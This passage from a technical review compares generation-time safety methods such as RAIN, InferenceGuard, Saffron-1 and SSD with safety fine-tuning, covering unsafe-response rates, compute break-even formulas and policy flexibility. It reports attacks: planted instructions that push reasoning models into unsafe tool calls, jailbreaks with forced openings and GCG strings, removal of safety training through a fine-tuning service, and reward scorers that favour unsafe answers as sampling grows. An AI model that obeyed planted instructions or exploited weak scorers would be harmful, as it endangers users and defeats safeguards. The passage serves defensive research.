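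Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they graded the reasoning itself. On harmful requests, the models' safety dropped by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. For planted instructions, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20%, although this matters less in practice if the model only mentions the instruction and then ignores it. Writing a secret in the reasoning matters a great deal, because an attacker who can see the reasoning then has the secret.

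Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside software in the middle of their reasoning, then planting instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of the attacks with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% with 8,000. A filter on the final answer wouldn't stop an unsafe call, because the model would already have made it.

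## Costs, gains and conditions of use compared

Fine-tuning usually needs less computation than look-ahead once a model has many users, because training happens once while look-ahead runs for every response. Look-ahead is better when safety rules change often or the model's owner can't retrain it. Look-ahead search does not reliably beat sampling complete responses. Its results depend mostly on how accurately a scorer rates unfinished text and how often the system must call the scorer.

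The table gives one safety result for each main system, then for two fine-tuning methods. Controlled Decoding is missing because its best-known result concerns response length.

| Method | What is scored | What must be trained | Extra cost per response | Unsafe responses, before → after | Model and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | Short runs of tokens, by the model itself | Nothing | 4.4× the time | 17.8% → 3.0% | LLaMA 30B, 2023 |
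| DeAL | A trial continuation of each candidate token | Small reward model | Up to 320 trial tokens per token, in a keyword test | 57% → 0% | MPT-7B-Instruct, 2024 |
| ARGS with a cost model | The unfinished text plus each candidate token | Cost model | 71× the time | 70.5% → 18.4% | Alpaca-7B, 2025 |
| InferenceGuard | Blocks of 32 tokens | Reward model, cost model and critic | 65× the time | 70.5% → 9.0% | Alpaca-7B, 2025 |
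| Saffron-1 | All candidate tokens in one call | Scorer | As much computation as 32 samples | 89.7% → 40.9% | Llama 3 8B, 2025 |
| SSD | Candidate tokens, by a small safe model | The small model | 0.89× the time | 33.0% → 3.6% | Llama-2-7B-chat, 2025 |
| ALIGNBEAM | Opening tokens, then three complete responses | Nothing | 4.6× to 6.6× the time | 45.8% → 10.8% | Average of five models, 2026 |
| Best-of-20 with LARA | Complete responses | Reward model and cost model | 20 samples | Close to SafeDPO, on charts only | Llama-3.2-3B, 2026 |
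| Safe RLHF | Complete responses, during training | The model itself, reward model and cost model | None | 53.1% → 2.5% | Alpaca-7B, 2023 |
| Training to recover | Nothing | The model itself | None | 42.1% → 2.8% | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2024 |

### Why the gains can't be ranked

The order of the rows depends on whether improvement means the fall in percentage points or the share of unsafe responses removed. RAIN has the smallest fall, 14.8 points, but it removed 83% of the unsafe responses. Saffron-1 has a fall of 48.8 points but removed only 54%. Among the generation-time methods, SSD ranks second to last by points and second by share.

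The definition of "unsafe" also differs between rows. For RAIN, it means GPT-4 labelled an answer to a sensitive question harmful. For InferenceGuard and ARGS, it means a response exceeded a budget, according to the same cost model that guided the search. The Saffron-1, SSD and recovery-training figures come from forced openings, which make the starting rate much higher on some models than on others. DeAL's perfect score comes from about 30 prompts.

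A single method's results can vary across models and attacks by more than the gaps between rows in the table. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding stopped nearly all optimised attack strings but hardly any forced openings. RAIN worked well on LLaMA 30B but barely helped a 7-billion-parameter model on AdvBench. To choose between two methods, a developer would have to test both on the same model and prompts, using a judge that neither method uses.

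### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

The costs are easier to compare than the gains. Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. For a model with P parameters, one pass of fine-tuning on D tokens therefore costs 6 × P × D. A generation-time method that multiplies the cost of generation by m adds 2 × P × (m − 1) for each token the user receives. The two costs are equal after this many generated tokens:

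break-even = 3 × D ÷ (m − 1)

At m = 4 the break-even point is D, so the method no longer saves compute once the model has generated as many tokens as the fine-tuning set contains. The next table assumes a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens and responses of 300 tokens.

| Method | Overhead m | Break-even in tokens | Break-even in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, in its original test | 1.9 | 33 million | 111,000 |
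| RAIN | 4.36 | 8.9 million | 30,000 |
| Best-of-20, without scoring | 20 | 1.6 million | 5,300 |
| InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B | 65 | 0.47 million | 1,600 |

These are small numbers for a public chat service, and they are even smaller if the fine-tuning set is small. Qi and colleagues used only 256 safety examples to train a model to recover from harmful openings. If each example is 300 tokens long, and we leave out the ordinary requests they mixed in, RAIN would break even after about 230 responses.

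However, a developer that has to retrain often could spend less on RAIN than on repeated fine-tuning with 10 million tokens. An example is a company that revises its safety rules every week for a specialist model that answers a few thousand questions a week. It would still have to accept slower responses.

Some of the overheads are ratios of time, which can differ a lot from ratios of computation. InferenceGuard samples about 128 tokens for each one it returns, so its break-even point comes at least twice as early when measured in operations. SSD has no break-even point when measured in time, because it is faster than plain generation. But it probably uses more operations, since the small model adds work and the large model checks draft tokens that the system throws away. Khanov and colleagues calculate that ARGS increases computation by a constant factor of k, the number of candidate tokens.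 The measured factor of 1.9 with k = 10 is much lower, while the 71 in the first table comes from a different implementation with k = 20.

### What the calculation leaves out

Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the formula assumes, because the model has to generate its own training responses. Li and colleagues count four models in standard RLHF: the language model being trained, a value model, a reward model and a reference model. If all four are the same size, each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to generate, 2 to score, 2 to compare with the reference model, and 12 to train the language model and the value model. The total is 18 instead of 6, which moves the break-even point at m = 4 from D to 3D. Safe RLHF adds a cost model to these four.

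Generation-time methods can also require training, sometimes with more compute than the fine-tuning they replace. Ji and colleagues list 50 epochs, or passes through the data, for InferenceGuard's critic. The critic has a tenth as many parameters as the language model, so 50 passes take about as much compute as five passes of fine-tuning the language model on the same text. Sampling the 187,000 responses the critic learned from adds the equivalent of about a third of a fine-tuning pass. InferenceGuard with its critic therefore takes more compute to prepare than a single pass of fine-tuning, and it also uses more for every response. The version without the critic avoids this preparation and was only about three points less safe on Alpaca.

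Chittepu and colleagues trained Safe RLHF on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors. They used two for SafeDPO and two for the reward and cost models that best-of-20 relies on. They don't say how long each run lasted, so the total compute is unknown, but best-of-20 clearly required training even though it doesn't fine-tune the language model. Avoiding fine-tuning saves compute when a developer reuses the same scoring models for several language models.

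Both approaches need people to label preference data, unless a method uses an existing scorer or, like RAIN, the model's own judgment. For a small model, labelling may well cost more than the computation. The formula also leaves out memory, and RAIN needs less of it than RLHF.

Delay matters separately from cost because best-of-N can draw its samples in parallel. In the InferenceGuard experiments, one response from Alpaca-7B took 1.1 seconds, while 100 samples took 29 seconds, only about 26 times as long. Going from 100 to 500 samples raised the time fivefold, to 145 seconds, presumably because the processors were already fully occupied. A provider with enough spare hardware could make these times much shorter.

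### Search against sampling

LLaMA 30B was harmless 97.0% of the time with RAIN, compared with 88.1% when the model picked the best of 500 samples, a method called best-of-N. But later, the Saffron-1 study found that best-of-N outperformed beam search and tree search, and the LARA study found that it outperformed three token-level methods. Differences in the judge, the task or how the researchers counted computation could each explain the conflict.

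Inaccurate self-evaluation explains why the 500 samples gained so little, but not why RAIN did better. On LLaMA 7B, whose self-evaluation was 52% accurate, sampling gained nothing and RAIN gained 4.9 points. On LLaMA 30B, whose self-evaluation was 81% accurate, sampling gained 5.9 points and RAIN gained 14.8. RAIN's lead was therefore larger on the model with more accurate self-evaluation, 8.9 points against 4.9, when it should have been smaller if inaccurate self-evaluation were the whole problem.

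How finely the score is graded may matter more. Many of the 500 responses probably tied for the top score, and RAIN's averaging would have broken such ties. In the Saffron-1 study, Llama Guard scored responses on a much finer scale, so best-of-N could pick out a single safest one. This explanation is plausible, but the RAIN paper did not test it by giving RAIN and best-of-500 the same graded score.

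The choice of scorer matters even without search. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* tested two ranking models and found that, with the less suitable one, the ranking score rose as the number of samples grew, while GPT-5-mini's rating, which penalised unsafe and unresponsive answers, fell.

Scoring unfinished text is harder than scoring finished text, which explains part of the LARA result. Chittepu and colleagues say this is why ARGS and PARGS did worse than Controlled Decoding, the only one of the three methods that predicts the final outcome.

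Computation accounts for much of the rest. In units of one pass through the language model per token, and with scoring models of the same size, the LARA methods cost roughly:

- 60 for best-of-20, with 20 passes to write the responses and 40 to score them for reward and cost
- 101 for ARGS, with one pass to write and 100 to score 50 candidates twice
- 3 for Controlled Decoding, whose two value functions each rate the whole vocabulary at once

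ARGS performed worse than sampling despite using more computation. Controlled Decoding also performed worse than sampling but used only about a twentieth as much computation, so the study doesn't show which of the two is better with the same amount of computation. In the RAIN experiment, sampling performed worse than RAIN despite using more computation and taking 500 times as long as plain generation.

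The InferenceGuard experiments offer another check, because they ran search and sampling with the same scoring models and the same budget rule. These are the results for Alpaca-7B:

| Method | Seconds | Safety rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 128 candidates | 39 | 58.9% | 8.29 |
| Best of 200 | 58 | 60.1% | 7.51 |
| Beam search, 256 candidates | 82 | 61.8% | 8.69 |
| Best of 500 | 145 | 65.7% | 7.78 |
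| InferenceGuard without critic | 65 | 88.1% | 7.08 |

Ordinary beam search and best-of-N were about equally safe for the same amount of time, and their safety rose slowly as time increased. Beam search earned a higher reward than best-of-N. InferenceGuard, which allows second attempts, was much safer than both, so step-by-step search did little for safety here until the system could also abandon a failing path.

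The advantage of search over sampling also depends on the task. InferenceGuard's lead over sampling was much larger on Alpaca, where safe responses are rare, than on Beaver-7B-v3. But safe continuations were probably also rare under the Saffron-1 study's forced openings, where beam search and tree search did worse than sampling. They did better only after Qiu and colleagues reduced the scorer's compute enough to evaluate many partial responses.

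The Saffron-1 study is the best controlled of these comparisons because it held the language model, prompts and computation fixed. It supports treating best-of-N as the strongest baseline when each judgment of unfinished text takes a lot of computation. It provides less evidence about longer responses, where a search has more chances to correct mistakes and a complete bad sample wastes more computation.

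### Who can switch the protection off

Like Saffron-1, any look-ahead system protects a model only when its provider runs the model. The safety a model gains from fine-tuning stays in its weights, but someone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

If a provider keeps the weights but lets customers fine-tune the model, a look-ahead system on the provider's own servers would still run after a customer broke the model's safety training. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for $0.20. How well the look-ahead system worked after such an attack would depend on its scorer. Llama Guard classifies text, so it can score any model's output. InferenceGuard's critic takes the internal activity of one particular model as input, and fine-tuning changes that activity.

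### Changing the rules and connecting the models

Methods also differ in what they need from the language model and in how quickly a developer can change the safety policy.

| Method | Access needed | Same vocabulary needed | To change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Complete responses | No | Change the scorer or its weight |
| RAIN | Token probabilities and control of the prefix | No second language model | Rewrite the evaluation question |
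| InferenceGuard with critic | Internal activity | Critic fits one model | Change the penalty, or retrain the critic for new costs |
| Saffron-1 | Token probabilities | Yes, for the scorer | Retrain the scorer |
| SSD | Token probabilities from both models | Yes | Retrain the small model |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | No | Retrain the model |

With LARA, a developer can tighten the limit on average harm very quickly, because the existing calibration responses and their scores are still valid. Adding a new kind of harm takes longer because the cost model has to learn it first. RAIN needs only a new sentence in its prompt to cover a new kind of harm, but the model may not judge it well.

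SSD's small model can come from another family if the vocabularies match, but matching vocabularies don't guarantee good results. Wang and colleagues, who developed SSD, used much stronger steering for Vicuna than for Llama 2, setting α to 2 instead of 0.8 in the safety mode. Even so, SSD was slightly worse than SafeDecoding on Vicuna against three other jailbreak attacks, and they suspect that the two models' different conversational styles caused this.

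One setting may not suit every attack. For Llama-2-7B, raising α in the helpfulness mode weakened the protection against forced openings but lowered the success rate of GCG strings from 6% to 2%. The GCG rates are all multiples of 2%, so the improvement may be only a couple of prompts.

A system that filters samples and then ranks them needs a further check before anyone increases the number of samples. *Safety Hacking* suggests comparing how many unsafe and safe responses pass the filter with very high reward scores. If the unsafe responses reach the top scores first as sampling grows, more computation will make the output less safe. The check requires a second, more reliable judge, at least for a test set.

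### Training on the results of search

A developer can also use search to write safe responses and then fine-tune the model on them, an idea that Li and colleagues left untested for RAIN.

The earlier formula gives an idea of when it would pay. Writing D tokens with search costs 2 × m × P × D, and training on them costs another 6 × P × D. Compared with running the search for every user, the investment pays for itself after this many tokens:

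break-even = D × (m + 3) ÷ (m − 1)

That is about 2.2 times the size of the training set for RAIN, where m is 4.36, and about 1.06 times for a method with an overhead of 65. If the system has already generated the responses for users, they require no extra computation, and the original formula applies.

In the RAIN paper, RLAIF, which uses a model's judgments for training, made LLaMA 30B about as harmless as RAIN did. This suggests that fine-tuning can provide much of the benefit of self-evaluation during generation, although RLAIF did not train on RAIN's outputs. *STAIR* shows that training on data from tree search is practical.

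Training on search results gives up some advantages of search. The judge's mistakes carry over into the new weights, and changing the policy requires retraining. If the training set contains only the final safe responses, the model may also learn little more than how to begin a refusal. The search tree can help avoid this because it stores harmful branches next to safer ones. A developer could join the start of a harmful branch to a refusal, much as Qi and colleagues did by hand, or use a harmful branch and a safer one as a preference pair for DPO.

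### Current practice

Safety training and separate filters are the established tools. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current language models rely on supervised fine-tuning and preference training for safety. *Safety Hacking*, from August 2026, describes it as typical to filter samples and then rank them. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are ready-made models for the filtering step and can check a user's request as well as the response.

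Filters of this kind check text after the model has written it, so they need no access to token probabilities and work with any vocabulary. The research papers that introduced RAIN, ARGS, InferenceGuard, Saffron-1 and SSD tested them on open models, and none reports their use in a commercial product.
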